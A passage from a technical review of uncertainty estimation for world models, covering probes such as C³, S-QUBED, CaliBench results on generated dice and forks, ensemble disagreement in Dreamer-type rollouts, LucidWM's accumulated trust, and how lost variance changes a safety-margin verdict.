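CoMP-UKF was best or close to best in every column, but its lead over simpler methods was small. The estimator in the third row, adapted from Jazbec and colleagues, keeps each weight draw fixed along the path, so it avoids the collapse. On LIBERO-90 with the plain layer, it scored 0.770 in half the time CoMP-UKF took to score 0.783. Widening the layer did not help every estimator.

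On robomimic, an ensemble of only two separately trained policies reached 0.831, more than any last-layer method. The ensemble's score measured how much the two policies' velocities differed along the path. The same score on draws from the plain last layer reached 0.772. The gap probably reflects uncertainty in the earlier layers, which a last-layer posterior cannot represent, however accurately the sampler propagates the last layer's uncertainty.

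A final experiment used the estimators to select demonstrations for fine-tuning SmolVLA, a policy with about 0.6 billion weights. With the widened layer, selection with CoMP-UKF raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points more than random selection did, with a standard deviation of 2.1 across five policies. BayesDiff's gain fell from 2.7 points with 10 sampling steps to −2.9 with 50. The results vary too much between policies to rank the methods closely, but BayesDiff's decline with more steps is what we would expect from the theorem.

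### From actions to video

CoMP's computation grows with the number of outputs D, which is 70 for LIBERO-90 and 350 for SmolVLA. On SmolVLA, CoMP-UKF took 3.4 seconds per decision, about three times as long as measuring velocity disagreement between last-layer draws. For a clip of 16 colour frames at 256 × 256 pixels, D is about 3.1 million, so CoMP-UKF would need 6.3 million network evaluations per solver step and 40 TB to store the covariance P. If the model worked on a compressed version with 65,536 numbers, CoMP-UKF would still need 131,073 evaluations per step and 17 GB for P.

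The simplest alternative is to draw a modest number of weight settings and hold each one fixed for the whole path. With 20 draws and 50 steps, this takes 1,000 passes instead of 50, whatever the size of the output. The standard deviation estimated from 20 draws has a relative error of about 16 per cent.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues suggest propagating a low-rank covariance, which they have not built. One way to do it would be to choose r directions v_k in weight space, each scaled by its posterior standard deviation, and carry one output-sized vector d_k for each:

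d_k ← d_k + (1/T) · (∂u/∂x · d_k + ∂u/∂θ · v_k), starting from zero.

The final covariance is approximately Σ_k d_k d_kᵀ. Because v_k stays the same at every step, its effects add up coherently, and in the one-dimensional example the formula gives exactly s². Standard software computes each update with one forward-mode derivative, which takes as much computation as a few network passes, so 20 directions would need well under 100 extra passes per step. As with any truncated covariance, the result is too low.

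The sum of all pixel variances would also be a poor safety signal for video, because a slight change in the brightness of the sky can add more to it than a pedestrian does. A planner needs the uncertainty of a specific quantity, such as the gap to an obstacle. If g is a differentiable function that reads this gap from the generated frames, its variance is approximately Σ_k (∇g · d_k)². With separate weight draws, the developer can measure the gap in each generated clip and compute the variance of those measurements. Either way, the correlations between outputs matter. If 16 successive movements each have an error of 1 millimetre, the total error is 16 millimetres if the errors are fully correlated but only 4 if they are independent. BayesDiff's usual version keeps only the individual variances, so it cannot distinguish these cases. In a video world model, the same weight draw should also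 carry over from one generated clip to the next, as an epinet's index does in a rollout.

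## Estimating uncertainty in video generators

The legged robot's state had 45 measurements per step. NVIDIA's video model Cosmos3-Super generates five-second clips of 121 frames at 1280 × 704 pixels, according to the settings listed in *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026). Each clip consists of 327 million numbers, about a hundred times as many as the 16-frame clip for which tracking a covariance between outputs was already impractical.

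Compressing the frames helps, but the compressor is itself a learned model that can be wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-weight world model on 427 hours of simulated control tasks. Its tokenizer, the network that compresses each frame, turns 150,528 pixel values into 4,096 numbers. On ten tasks absent from training, the tokenizer's average reconstruction quality fell from 38 to 17 decibels, or roughly a hundred times more squared error. Given an unfamiliar maze, it could put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. Because this feature collapse happened at the input of the whole system, the rest of the model then predicted the future of the wrong maze.

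The second obstacle is the compute needed for training. That model took 38 GPU-days to pretrain, and commercial video models are far larger. The third is that many different videos can be equally correct. Two clips of a van turning left can differ in almost every pixel because the leaves and shadows move differently, and this variation does not show whether the model has learned how vans turn.

### A probe that predicts the generator's errors

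Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, rejected ensembles because video models typically have billions of weights. Their method, C³, treats uncertainty as a classification problem. They attach a small transformer, the probe, to a video generator that works on latent frames. For every number in the latent video, the probe outputs the probability that this number is within a distance ε of its true value. Training works as follows:

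1. Take a recorded clip and the robot's actions, add noise, and let the generator predict the velocity, as in ordinary diffusion training.
2. Label each latent number accurate if the velocity error is below a threshold, and inaccurate otherwise.
3. Give the probe the generator's features from its second-to-last layer, along with the action and the noise level, and let it predict the labels.
4. Update the probe with a proper scoring rule, and block its gradients from reaching the generator.

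Step 2 avoids running the whole sampler during training, but the labels then measure the error of one denoising step rather than that of a finished clip.

A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score, for instance, is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 for an accurate prediction and 0 for an inaccurate one. If 70 per cent of similar predictions are accurate, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while both 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.25. Training a probe with such a loss therefore penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence on its training data.

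Mei, Yin and colleagues built three versions, which differ in how they set the threshold. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and error on test data, which should be negative.

| Version | What the probe outputs | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | The chance that the error is below one preset threshold | −0.373 |
| Multi-class | A probability for each of several error ranges | Positive overall, −0.130 for errors up to 0.2 |
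| Continuous scale | The chance that the error is below any threshold the user enters | −0.172 |

They attribute the multi-class version's positive correlation to the scarcity of large errors in the training data, which left too few examples in the upper ranges. This is a serious weakness for safety, because large errors are the ones a safety check has to catch.

### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar scenes

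The main data came from Bridge, a set of recordings of a WidowX robot arm in 24 environments. On 110 test trajectories, all three versions had low calibration errors, and the fixed-scale version had the lowest. Mei, Yin and colleagues also trained the continuous-scale version on part of DROID, a more varied dataset filmed with several cameras around a different arm. On DROID, the continuous-scale version had an expected calibration error of 0.073, and in the worst confidence bin the probe's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.174.

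As the earlier crash-risk example showed, well-calibrated estimates can still rank cases poorly. The correlations of −0.172 on Bridge and −0.149 on DROID suggest that the continuous-scale probe separates good regions from bad ones only weakly. Individual examples look more convincing. For example, when the generator invented a green object in the robot's gripper, the probe marked that region as uncertain.

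Calibration also depended on how the generator was trained. Diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, raised the calibration error to about 0.33 because the probe became much too underconfident. This matters for long predictions because developers use the technique for models that generate video frame by frame, as many world models do.

To test unfamiliar scenes, Mei, Yin and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, coloured lighting, more clutter, new target objects and an altered gripper. The calibration error was 0.100 and the worst bin was off by 0.171, which they describe as a very small loss of calibration. The result is encouraging, but it pools five different conditions and does not show how reliably low confidence separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. The changes also mostly affected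 how the scenes looked. Even when altering the gripper, the researchers attached light objects such as a towel so that the robot would move in nearly the same way. Black ice is the opposite case, because the road looks familiar but the car moves differently. Mei, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

### Does predicting error measure ignorance?

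The probe's confidence covers every source of error, including randomness. Suppose the true outcome has mean μ and variance σ², and the generator draws its prediction from a distribution with mean μ̂ and variance σ̂². The expected squared error is then

E[(x̂ − x)²] = (μ̂ − μ)² + σ̂² + σ².

If we code the van's left turn at the junction as −1 and its right turn as +1, a generator that has learned the probabilities perfectly has μ̂ = μ = 0 and σ̂² = σ² = 1, so its expected squared error is 2. A good probe will therefore give low confidence at that junction however much data the model has seen. C³ also marked areas hidden behind the robot's arm as uncertain, which is sensible, but more training data would not reveal what is behind the arm in a particular scene.

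Mei, Yin and colleagues justify their definition by the user's need for a probability that each part of the video is right, and they do not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Their formal result, titled "Uncertainty Decomposition", proves only that an optimal probe is calibrated. It does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Error prediction can plausibly capture ignorance that an ensemble misses, because a probe learns from the generator's actual errors, including those that all members of an ensemble would share. In a simulator, a developer could also measure σ² with repeated runs and subtract the part of the error due to chance. The remainder would be close to epistemic uncertainty as this reference defines it, at least for scenes like those used to train the probe.

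The argument fails for the scenes that matter most, those unlike the training clips. The probe's training data include no errors on ice, so its confidence there depends on whether the generator's features distinguish ice from wet asphalt. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) makes a related objection to existing estimates for world models: they are computed from the prediction, so they still indicate high confidence in situations absent from the model's training data. C³ also trains the probe on the same clips as the generator. If the generator fits those clips better than new ones, the probe will underestimate the errors on new clips. Training the probe on held-out clips would fix the second problem but not the first.

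C³ therefore predicts total error, and its confidence should not replace σ in a bound meant to cover unfamiliar states. Later work has used the same idea for other purposes. *ConfAL-WM* (2026) trains a similar probe on a frozen world model and uses it to select new training data. This works best if low confidence means that more data would help. Since low confidence can also reflect randomness, the method could keep selecting recordings of vans at junctions. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to score eight-frame chunks of generated video for hallucination, and uses the scores when training a robot policy.

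### Splitting the variety of generated videos

Many video models are available only as a paid service, so outsiders cannot read their features or change their weights. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) introduces S-QUBED, a method that needs only a text prompt and the resulting videos. It assumes that generation happens in two stages, in which the system first turns the user's prompt ℓ into a detailed prompt Z and then turns Z into a video V. Commercial systems often do rewrite prompts with a language model. The method estimates the uncertainty of each stage separately:

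1. Ask a language model for ten more specific versions of the prompt. For "a cat doing something", one might be "a cat eating on a couch".
2. Convert each version into a vector of length one with a text-embedding network, and measure how widely the ten vectors point in different directions. This is the aleatoric uncertainty, h(Z | ℓ).
3. Generate ten videos from each detailed prompt, convert them into vectors with a video-recognition network, and measure their variety in the same way.
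4. Average the ten results from step 3. This is the epistemic uncertainty, h(V | Z).
5. Add the two parts to get the total.

To measure variety, the method fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a vector x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it. The entropy is calculated from κ. On a sphere in three dimensions, it is 2.53 nats for vectors spread evenly in all directions, 0.54 for κ = 10 and −1.77 for κ = 100. The fit uses only ten vectors, and the average of ten random unit vectors has length about 0.3 instead of 0, so scattered videos look somewhat clustered and the method understates the highest uncertainties.

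The sum in step 5 is also, strictly, the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt, not the entropy of the video alone. If the ten detailed prompts differ only in wording and all lead to the same kind of video, h(Z | ℓ) still adds their differences to the estimated uncertainty about the video.

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar tested the method on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, with prompts from two collections of captioned videos, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They generated 100 videos for each prompt. They also wanted to use Google's Veo 3, but could generate only 5 to 20 videos a month with it.

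To test whether higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which is the share of prompt pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. To choose a measure of accuracy, they first had people rank ten prompts by vagueness, then compared this ranking with four measures of how close the generated videos were to the original. Three standard measures of visual similarity showed no significant relationship with vagueness. Only the CLIP score, which compares what the videos depict, fell significantly as the prompts became vaguer. This supports comparing videos by meaning, though CLIP's insensitivity to distances is a drawback.

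The table shows how confident the researchers could be that each estimate was negatively correlated with accuracy.

| Estimate | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 99% | 89.9% |
| Aleatoric part | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Epistemic part | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Only two of the six results reach the conventional 95 per cent level. These levels indicate how unlikely the correlation is to be a coincidence, not how strong it is. To test each of the two parts of the uncertainty, the researchers used only the prompts for which S-QUBED itself estimated the other part to be lowest. The test therefore cannot independently show that the method assigns uncertainty to the right part.

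### Variety within one set of weights

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar call h(V | Z) epistemic because, they argue, a detailed prompt removes the ambiguity in the request, so any remaining variety must come from the model's limited knowledge. They imagine a model trained only on cats and dogs and asked to generate a lion. Some of its videos might show a large cat meowing in a park, and others an animal barking in a forest.

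This reasoning leaves out randomness in the world, such as the van's direction at the junction, which no prompt can determine. A model that lacks knowledge can also generate videos that don't vary. The paper opens with a request for a video of "Jeff Einstein", for which the model generated Albert Einstein. If every seed gave Albert Einstein, S-QUBED would report low epistemic uncertainty even though the videos showed the wrong man.

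S-QUBED has only one weight setting, and its h(V | Z) is an entropy of that setting's predictions. It therefore estimates the aleatoric term that is subtracted in mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the standard separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to language models. It defines epistemic uncertainty by how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, compared with how much its own answers vary.

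Variety across seeds can still be a useful warning when the environment has little randomness. Hansen and Wang measured it in their world model and call it epistemic, as *EpicWorldModel* in effect does when it treats noise samples as an ensemble. They also measured how much a predicted latent frame changes after decoding and re-encoding, and how much the prediction moves between the sampler's steps. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each of the three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.8, in absolute value, with the quality of the predicted video. Most of their tasks are physics simulations in which the next state follows from the current state and the action, so a well-trained model should give nearly the same frame for every seed. The correlation would probably be weaker on a road with other drivers. The sequences also came from tasks the model had trained on. On unseen tasks, the re-encoding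 signal was high before fine-tuning, averaging 3.9, and fell to about 1 afterwards.

### Known odds and generated dice

CaliBench tests whether a video generator produces outcomes with the correct probabilities. Sadeghi and colleagues at the company Odyssey built nine scenes with known probabilities, such as a die roll, a ball at a symmetric fork and a person reaching a T-junction. Six video models generated 32 videos of each scene from the same starting image and prompt, with only the seed changing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the outcome of each video, and its labels matched those of human readers on 94 per cent of a sample.

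The score is the total variation distance, the share of probability that a model puts on the wrong outcomes. With about 32 videos, even a perfect model would by chance score around 0.07 on the fork and the junction and 0.16 on the die.

| Model | Ball at a fork | Person at a T-junction | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-2.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| SeeDance-2.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
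| Veo 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

In all 32 of Veo 3.1's die-roll videos, the die landed on the same face, and the model's pedestrian always turned the same way. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos to test, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. Usually the models put too much probability on a few outcomes, but sometimes a rare outcome appeared too often. Green came up in about 14 per cent of the readable roulette videos from three of the models, compared with 2.7 per cent of real spins.

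These results concern aleatoric uncertainty. They show that a developer who estimates the risk of a crash by counting crashes across seeds could badly overestimate or underestimate it. They do not measure uncertainty about a model's weights, and the errors may not come from the weights. Sadeghi and colleagues generated Cosmos3-Super's dice again with the same weights at seven levels of guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. The distance was 0.17 at the lowest level, about what a fair die would give by chance, and 0.51 at the highest. However, a third of the videos made with low guidance no longer showed a readable die.

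Dice also illustrate the problem with S-QUBED's definition. A model that always rolls the same face has an outcome entropy of zero, while one that rolls all six faces equally often has an entropy of 1.79 nats. To the extent that the video vectors encode the face, S-QUBED would assign less epistemic uncertainty to the first model, even though the second already has the correct odds for a fair die.

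### The missing comparison with an ensemble

No published study appears to have compared C³ or S-QUBED with an ensemble of separately trained video generators. The "ensemble" among the baselines of Mei, Yin and colleagues consists of repeated samples from one model. The variance of those samples had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, compared with 0.36 for C³, but it takes several times as much computation. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes uncertainty estimation for image and video generators as largely underexplored.

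The closest evidence comes from other kinds of world model. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), five models trained from different seeds predicted image features instead of video. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. For a state-based robot model, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that an ensemble of independent networks was about twice as well scaled as one with a shared trunk, but its spread was still about five times too small after 100 steps. A video ensemble would therefore also be an imperfect reference. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds a theoretical reason. When the data do not determine a prediction, the ensemble's disagreement depends on the size of the networks' random starting weights, which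 the developer chooses.

The experiment is feasible at moderate size. Pretraining five copies of Hansen and Wang's model would take about 190 GPU-days, or 24 days on the eight GPUs they used. Their tasks come with live simulators, so a tester could restart each scene many times to measure how random its outcomes are. The tester could then check how well the ensemble, a C³-type probe and the variation across seeds each track the error that randomness doesn't explain, using tasks left out of training. Sharing one tokenizer among the five models would reduce pretraining to 134 GPU-days, but they would then all share the tokenizer's errors, such as a misread maze.

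## Tracking uncertainty over long rollouts

The estimates described so far mostly cover a single prediction, whether of a state, an image or a short clip. A planner needs many predictions in a row, and after the first step the model takes its own previous output as input. Any error in that output carries over into the next prediction.

### How one-step errors compound

Suppose the model's error in one step is at most ε from any state on the real path. Suppose also that two inputs a distance of 1 apart lead to predictions at most L apart. If the rollout is a distance e_t from the real path after t steps, then

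e_{t+1} ≤ L · e_t + ε.

The term L · e_t is the old error after the model has processed it, and ε is the new error. If the error starts at zero, it is at most ε · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1) after H steps, or Hε if L = 1. With ε = 1 centimetre and 50 steps, this bound is 10 centimetres for L = 0.9, 50 centimetres for L = 1 and 11.6 metres for L = 1.1. A model with a small one-step error can therefore be useless after 50 steps if its dynamics amplify errors.

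A planner can use the same error growth to decide when to stop. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, estimates a trust horizon, the number of steps over which the error stays within a limit. Wang computes it from the one-step error and the rate at which errors grow, then adjusts it with a correction factor calibrated on data. For ε = 1 centimetre, L = 1.1 and a tolerance of 50 centimetres, the bound above allows 18 steps.

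Another option is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that many widely used systems still learn to predict only one or a few steps ahead, and reach longer horizons by repeating those predictions. Its model takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the outcome in one pass. Such a model can still be wrong about the distant future, but its uncertainty does not have to be propagated through a chain of predictions.

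### Redrawing or holding the ensemble member

PETS (Chua et al., 2018) tracks uncertainty in dynamics ensembles with particles, which are simulated copies of the system that start in the same state. Each particle moves according to one ensemble member's predicted mean and noise. In the TS1 scheme, each particle draws a new member at every step. In TS∞, it keeps the same member for the whole rollout, so epistemic and aleatoric variance can be separated as in a one-step ensemble.

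Redrawing the ensemble member or weight sample at each step lets errors cancel across steps, as it does in diffusion samplers. Over 50 steps of an uncertain but constant drift, this makes the epistemic variance 50 times smaller than keeping one draw throughout. The reduction is smaller when the system corrects itself, about 19-fold in the long run if each step also removes a tenth of the deviation from equilibrium. Each rollout in a safety estimate should therefore use one member or weight sample throughout.

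Many latent world models instead generate one path and use a separate ensemble to measure the disagreement at each state along it. This gives a series of one-step uncertainties, and it is an open question whether they are informative about the accumulated error.

### Disagreement and real error in Dreamer-type models

Berger and colleagues tested this on the recurrent state-space model, with a deterministic memory of 200 numbers and a random component of 30 numbers. They also tested a version whose random component was 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each, as in later Dreamer models. The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. For each task they trained five models from different seeds on 64 × 64 pixel images, each for a million environment steps.

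The experiment then had four parts:

1. Alongside each world model, they trained the five next-state predictors whose disagreement served as the epistemic uncertainty.
2. They ran the trained policy from 1,000 random starting points per model. From the resulting states they picked the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.
3. From each start they ran ten rollouts of 50 steps in which the model received no new images. For comparison, they ran others in which a new image corrected the latent state before every one-step prediction.
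4. They replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the real body positions with those that a decoder read from the latent states.

With new images, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and predictions from unfamiliar starts improved as the images arrived. Without new images, the error grew from both kinds of start. Disagreement, however, stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level while the error kept growing. Rejecting steps above a disagreement threshold would therefore remove the beginning of such a rollout and keep the later, worse part.

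Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, so that disagreement is weak evidence that the ensemble detects unfamiliar states. The choice also explains part of the later fall in disagreement, since extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It cannot explain why disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar starts while the error grew.

Berger and colleagues also subtracted the simulator's reward from the predicted reward at every step, over 5,000 rollouts for each setting. Rollouts without new images systematically overestimated the reward, whereas those with new images predicted it accurately. Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts without new images, so the policy learns from overestimated rewards.

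### The attractor explanation

Berger and colleagues propose that the latent dynamics contain attractors, regions towards which rollouts drift. The training data covered these regions well, so the five predictors agree there. A trained agent has spent much of its time performing well, so these regions also tend to have high rewards. For example, a rollout that starts with a skidding car could drift back to normal driving within a few steps and predict a safe arrival.

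Ensemble disagreement can fall during a rollout while the model's error grows. Suppose familiar states lie around 0, the real system starts at 10 and stays there, and the model halves the latent state at every step. After five steps the model predicts a state of about 0.3, so its error is about 9.7. If disagreement is proportional to the distance from 0, it has fallen to about 3 per cent of its starting value. Using the same ensemble member for the whole rollout would not help if every member had learned to halve the state.

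The evidence for attractors is mainly visual. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states of the best model for each task onto two dimensions, drew the average direction of movement in each area, and added individual rollouts. The unfamiliar rollouts joined the main flow. They found similar patterns in all four tasks and in both versions of the model, but they caution that this qualitative analysis offers observations, not definitive findings. The contrast with a state-based ensemble, whose unfamiliar rollout became unstable, comes from a single environment, a cheetah in a related benchmark. The growing gap between disagreement and error is better supported, because they measured both at every step over 500 rollouts for each task and type of start.

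They suspect the cause is how these models learn their latent space. Training compresses each image into a random code and penalises codes that the transition network did not predict. They therefore expect that better uncertainty estimation alone cannot solve the problem, and suggest restructuring the latent space or changing the training objective. This is plausible but untested. Their ensemble shared one encoder and scored one path, so the experiment does not show what uncertainty estimates several complete world models, each following its own rollout, would have produced.

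Until someone tests that, one-step disagreement is a poor basis for limiting the length of latent rollouts. The truncation rule Zymla and colleagues used works on measured robot states, where Berger and colleagues saw disagreement rise with error. Even there, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found that an independent ensemble's spread can be much too small over long rollouts.

### Training the variance to grow with the horizon

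If a model's uncertainty doesn't grow over a rollout on its own, a developer can train it to. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) pretrains a world model on videos without recorded actions. A probabilistic ensemble predicts frames at random distances into the future, and an extra loss encourages the predicted variance to increase with that distance. After fine-tuning for control, the model significantly outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

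Better control does not establish that the variance matches the prediction error. The loss rewards variance that grows with the horizon, so this growth shows that training worked, whether or not the error grows at the same rate. Because the pretraining videos contain no actions, part of the variance must also reflect uncertainty about what the agent will do, which a planner that supplies the actions does not have. A variance that depended only on the horizon would be the same for a 30-step rollout on dry asphalt as for one on ice.

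### Carrying doubt along the rollout

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* changes both the one-step estimate and the way it accumulates. The method, LucidWM, applies to models whose latent state consists of categorical variables. DreamerV3, for example, predicts each variable by mixing 99 per cent of the network's own prediction with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution, so that no class has a probability of zero. LucidWM replaces the fixed 1 per cent with a share u, the doubt, which varies with the state and action:

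u = W/(W + S).

Here S is the total evidence the network assigns to the transition, and W is a constant, usually 2. If the evidence corresponds to eight past observations, u is 0.2. DreamerV3's fixed 1 per cent is equivalent to 198 observations of every transition, including those absent from its training data.

The ordinary prediction loss cannot determine S, because the same prediction can rest on a lot of evidence or a little. LucidWM therefore adds a penalty that pulls S towards zero where the data do not support it. In a lookup table updated by Bayes' rule, S would equal the number of times the agent had taken a given action in a given state. A neural network shares its weights across situations, so whether its S reflects the agent's experience needs to be tested.

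The doubt then accumulates along the rollout. A step with doubt u has a trust value τ = (1 − u)/0.99, and the trust in step n is the product of the τ values up to and including that step. After two steps with a doubt of 0.4, trust falls to 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37 and cannot recover, even if the rollout returns to a familiar region. This addresses part of the problem that Berger and colleagues found. In an alternative that carried the doubt inside the latent state, the doubt from one step was lost by the next.

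LucidWM's doubt was a better signal of unfamiliar situations than ensemble disagreement. In one test, the agent trained in a maze with one room sealed off, and doubt was then compared between that room, once opened, and the rest of the maze. With DreamerV3 as the base model, doubt identified the new room with an AUROC of 0.77. Disagreement among three independently trained models scored 0.21, which means that they disagreed less in the new room than in the familiar parts of the maze. When random actions replaced the agent's own in imagined cheetah rollouts, doubt rose 2.3-fold, while disagreement among five transition heads rose by 4 per cent.

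The paper also tests its uncertainty estimates against real prediction error. In each run, the model predicted 15 steps ahead from each of 480 real states. The researchers discarded the fifth of the steps that a score ranked least reliable and measured how much this reduced the average error. Later steps usually have larger errors, so on three control tasks, discarding the latest steps worked as well as discarding the least trusted ones. To remove this effect, the researchers ranked steps only against others at the same depth. The table gives averages over ten runs on four tasks.

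| Score used to discard steps of equal depth | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Trust multiplied over the whole rollout | 11.0% |
| Trust multiplied over two steps | 9.3% |
| Doubt of a single step | 6.8% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 3.6% |
| Depth | 0.0% |

Accumulated trust therefore contains information that neither the depth nor the current step provides, though the gain is modest. The comparison does not include an ensemble, and 15 steps is less than a third of the rollout length in Berger and colleagues' experiment.

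A longer test followed one cheetah model through training. At six checkpoints, the model predicted the same 24 steps, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real images. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average estimated uncertainty over the 24 steps fell from 0.181 to 0.096, and the error fell to about a quarter of its initial value. For the first step alone, the uncertainty fell from 0.194 to 0.093, but the error fell to about a twenty-fifth. Uncertainty and error both fell, but no constant multiplier could convert the uncertainty into the size of the error in both cases. The paper does not report interval coverage.

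Trust also falls over a rollout even when the predictions are accurate. With a constant doubt of 0.1, it drops to 0.24 after 15 steps. This decline suits LucidWM, which uses trust to reduce the weight of distant imagined rewards, but a trust of 0.24 does not mean that the prediction has a 24 per cent chance of being correct.

In 48 rollouts of 40 steps with random actions, the latent states of a simulated walker moved away from the experienced region, both in the unmodified DreamerV3 and in LucidWM. This fits poorly with the attractor explanation. Berger and colleagues let the trained policy choose the actions, which may steer latent states back towards familiar behaviour. The policy cannot be the whole cause of their result, because the simulator executed the same actions and reached different states. Running both kinds of rollout on the same model would show how much the pull towards familiar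 states depends on the actions.

### Spread across sampled futures

*EpicWorldModel* avoids some of the chain by predicting several future latent states together. Its encoder compresses an image to 192 numbers. A flow-matching network then generates a block of future states from the past states and a planned sequence of actions. The planner draws several futures with different noise for each action sequence and computes their variance U, averaged over the 192 components. It chooses the sequence that minimises

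average squared distance to the goal − β · U.

The minus sign rewards uncertainty, so a robot looking for a fridge it cannot see should turn towards the part of the kitchen where the predicted futures differ most.

In a large visual maze, two versions of the method reached the goal in 84 and 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 64.5 per cent for a similar model that predicts a single future. Giving the single-future model twenty times as many candidate plans raised its success rate only to 74 per cent. Some of the gain came from U. In a simulated kitchen, when less than half of the goal was visible at the start, the robot succeeded in five of six attempts with the uncertainty bonus and one of six without it. When the goal was almost fully visible, it succeeded in 19 of 22 attempts with the bonus and 21 without it. These samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with U pointing towards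 hidden parts of the scene.

The experiments do not test whether U predicts error. The closest check compared sampled futures with the real one in 50 maze scenarios. The median distance from the real latent state to the nearest sample was 3.5, while the average distance from the starting point to the goal was 17.4. So at least one of the many samples usually came fairly close, but that can happen even when the spread of samples is much too wide or somewhat too narrow.

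Like other measures of variety across noise seeds, U also misses any error that all the samples share. If the fridge stood on the right in every training kitchen, the model could place it there in every sample, leaving U close to zero even in a kitchen where the fridge stands on the left.

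## Turning the estimate into a safety margin and testing it

The β · σ bound turns an uncertainty estimate into a decision to accept or reject an action. An error in σ endangers people when it causes an action to be accepted that should have been rejected, so testers should compare decisions as well as variances.

### How lost variance changes a verdict

Suppose a world model predicts that an action will leave 0.5 metres between a car and an obstacle, and the action is safe if this clearance stays above zero. A reference ensemble gives σ = 0.3 metres. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1 metres, so the check rejects the action.

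If the developer replaces the reference with networks that share the first 90 per cent of their training, the branching law predicts that they keep about 18 per cent of the variance. That law comes from language models and nobody has measured it for a world model, so the figure is only an illustration. The standard deviation falls to √0.18 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13 metres, the lower bound rises to about 0.25 metres, and the check accepts the same action. Assuming Gaussian errors, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 20 if the reference is right, but the smaller σ gives about 1 in 23,000.

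A much smaller loss of variance would also change this verdict, because the lower bound turns positive once a method keeps less than 69 per cent. Networks that share only an eighth of their training keep about 66 per cent, which puts the bound at 1 centimetre.

The reference and the 18 per cent ensemble disagree on every action with a predicted clearance between about 0.25 and 0.6 metres. Random test actions may rarely fall in that range, but a planner that looks for the shortest permitted route will often choose actions there, because that route tends to run close to the limit.

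### What one multiplier can repair

Recalibration multiplies σ by a constant, which is enough when σ is off by the same factor everywhere. In the example, a multiplier of 1/√0.18 ≈ 2.4 restores σ to 0.3 metres and the lower bound to −0.1.

A single multiplier fails if the fraction of variance lost varies by state. Suppose the ensemble keeps 64 per cent of the variance on dry roads but only 4 per cent on ice. Calibration on dry roads gives a multiplier of 1.25. If the 0.5-metre prediction is for an icy road, the ensemble's σ is 0.06, recalibration raises it to 0.075, and the lower bound is 0.35 metres. The right multiplier on ice is 5, but using it everywhere would make the dry-road intervals four times as wide as they should be. Separate multipliers would work only if the system can recognise ice and the developer has data from icy roads.

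A more flexible recalibration uses a curve that maps each reported σ to a corrected one. It still assigns the same corrected σ to two states with the same reported σ, even if the errors in one are typically four times as large. If the curve only rises, it also can't correct states ranked in the wrong order of uncertainty.

A multiplier helps least with errors that all members share. Suppose a trailer has a ramp that sticks out 0.7 metres, and no training scene contained such a ramp. All the networks predict a clearance of about 0.5 metres, with σ = 0.01, while the true clearance is −0.2. Covering this error would take a multiplier of 35. Adding a fixed 0.7 metres to every margin would also cover it, but the developer would need data from such trailers to know the size of the error.

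### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal prediction sets the multiplier from data with a proof of coverage. CLAPS, the last-layer method by Kim and colleagues, shows how it works:

1. Train a network that outputs a mean μ(x) and a noise variance h²(x), and freeze it.
2. Compute the last-layer covariance Σ, and add the epistemic variance to the noise: v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).
3. For each of n calibration examples that played no part in training, compute the score |y − μ(x)| / √v(x).
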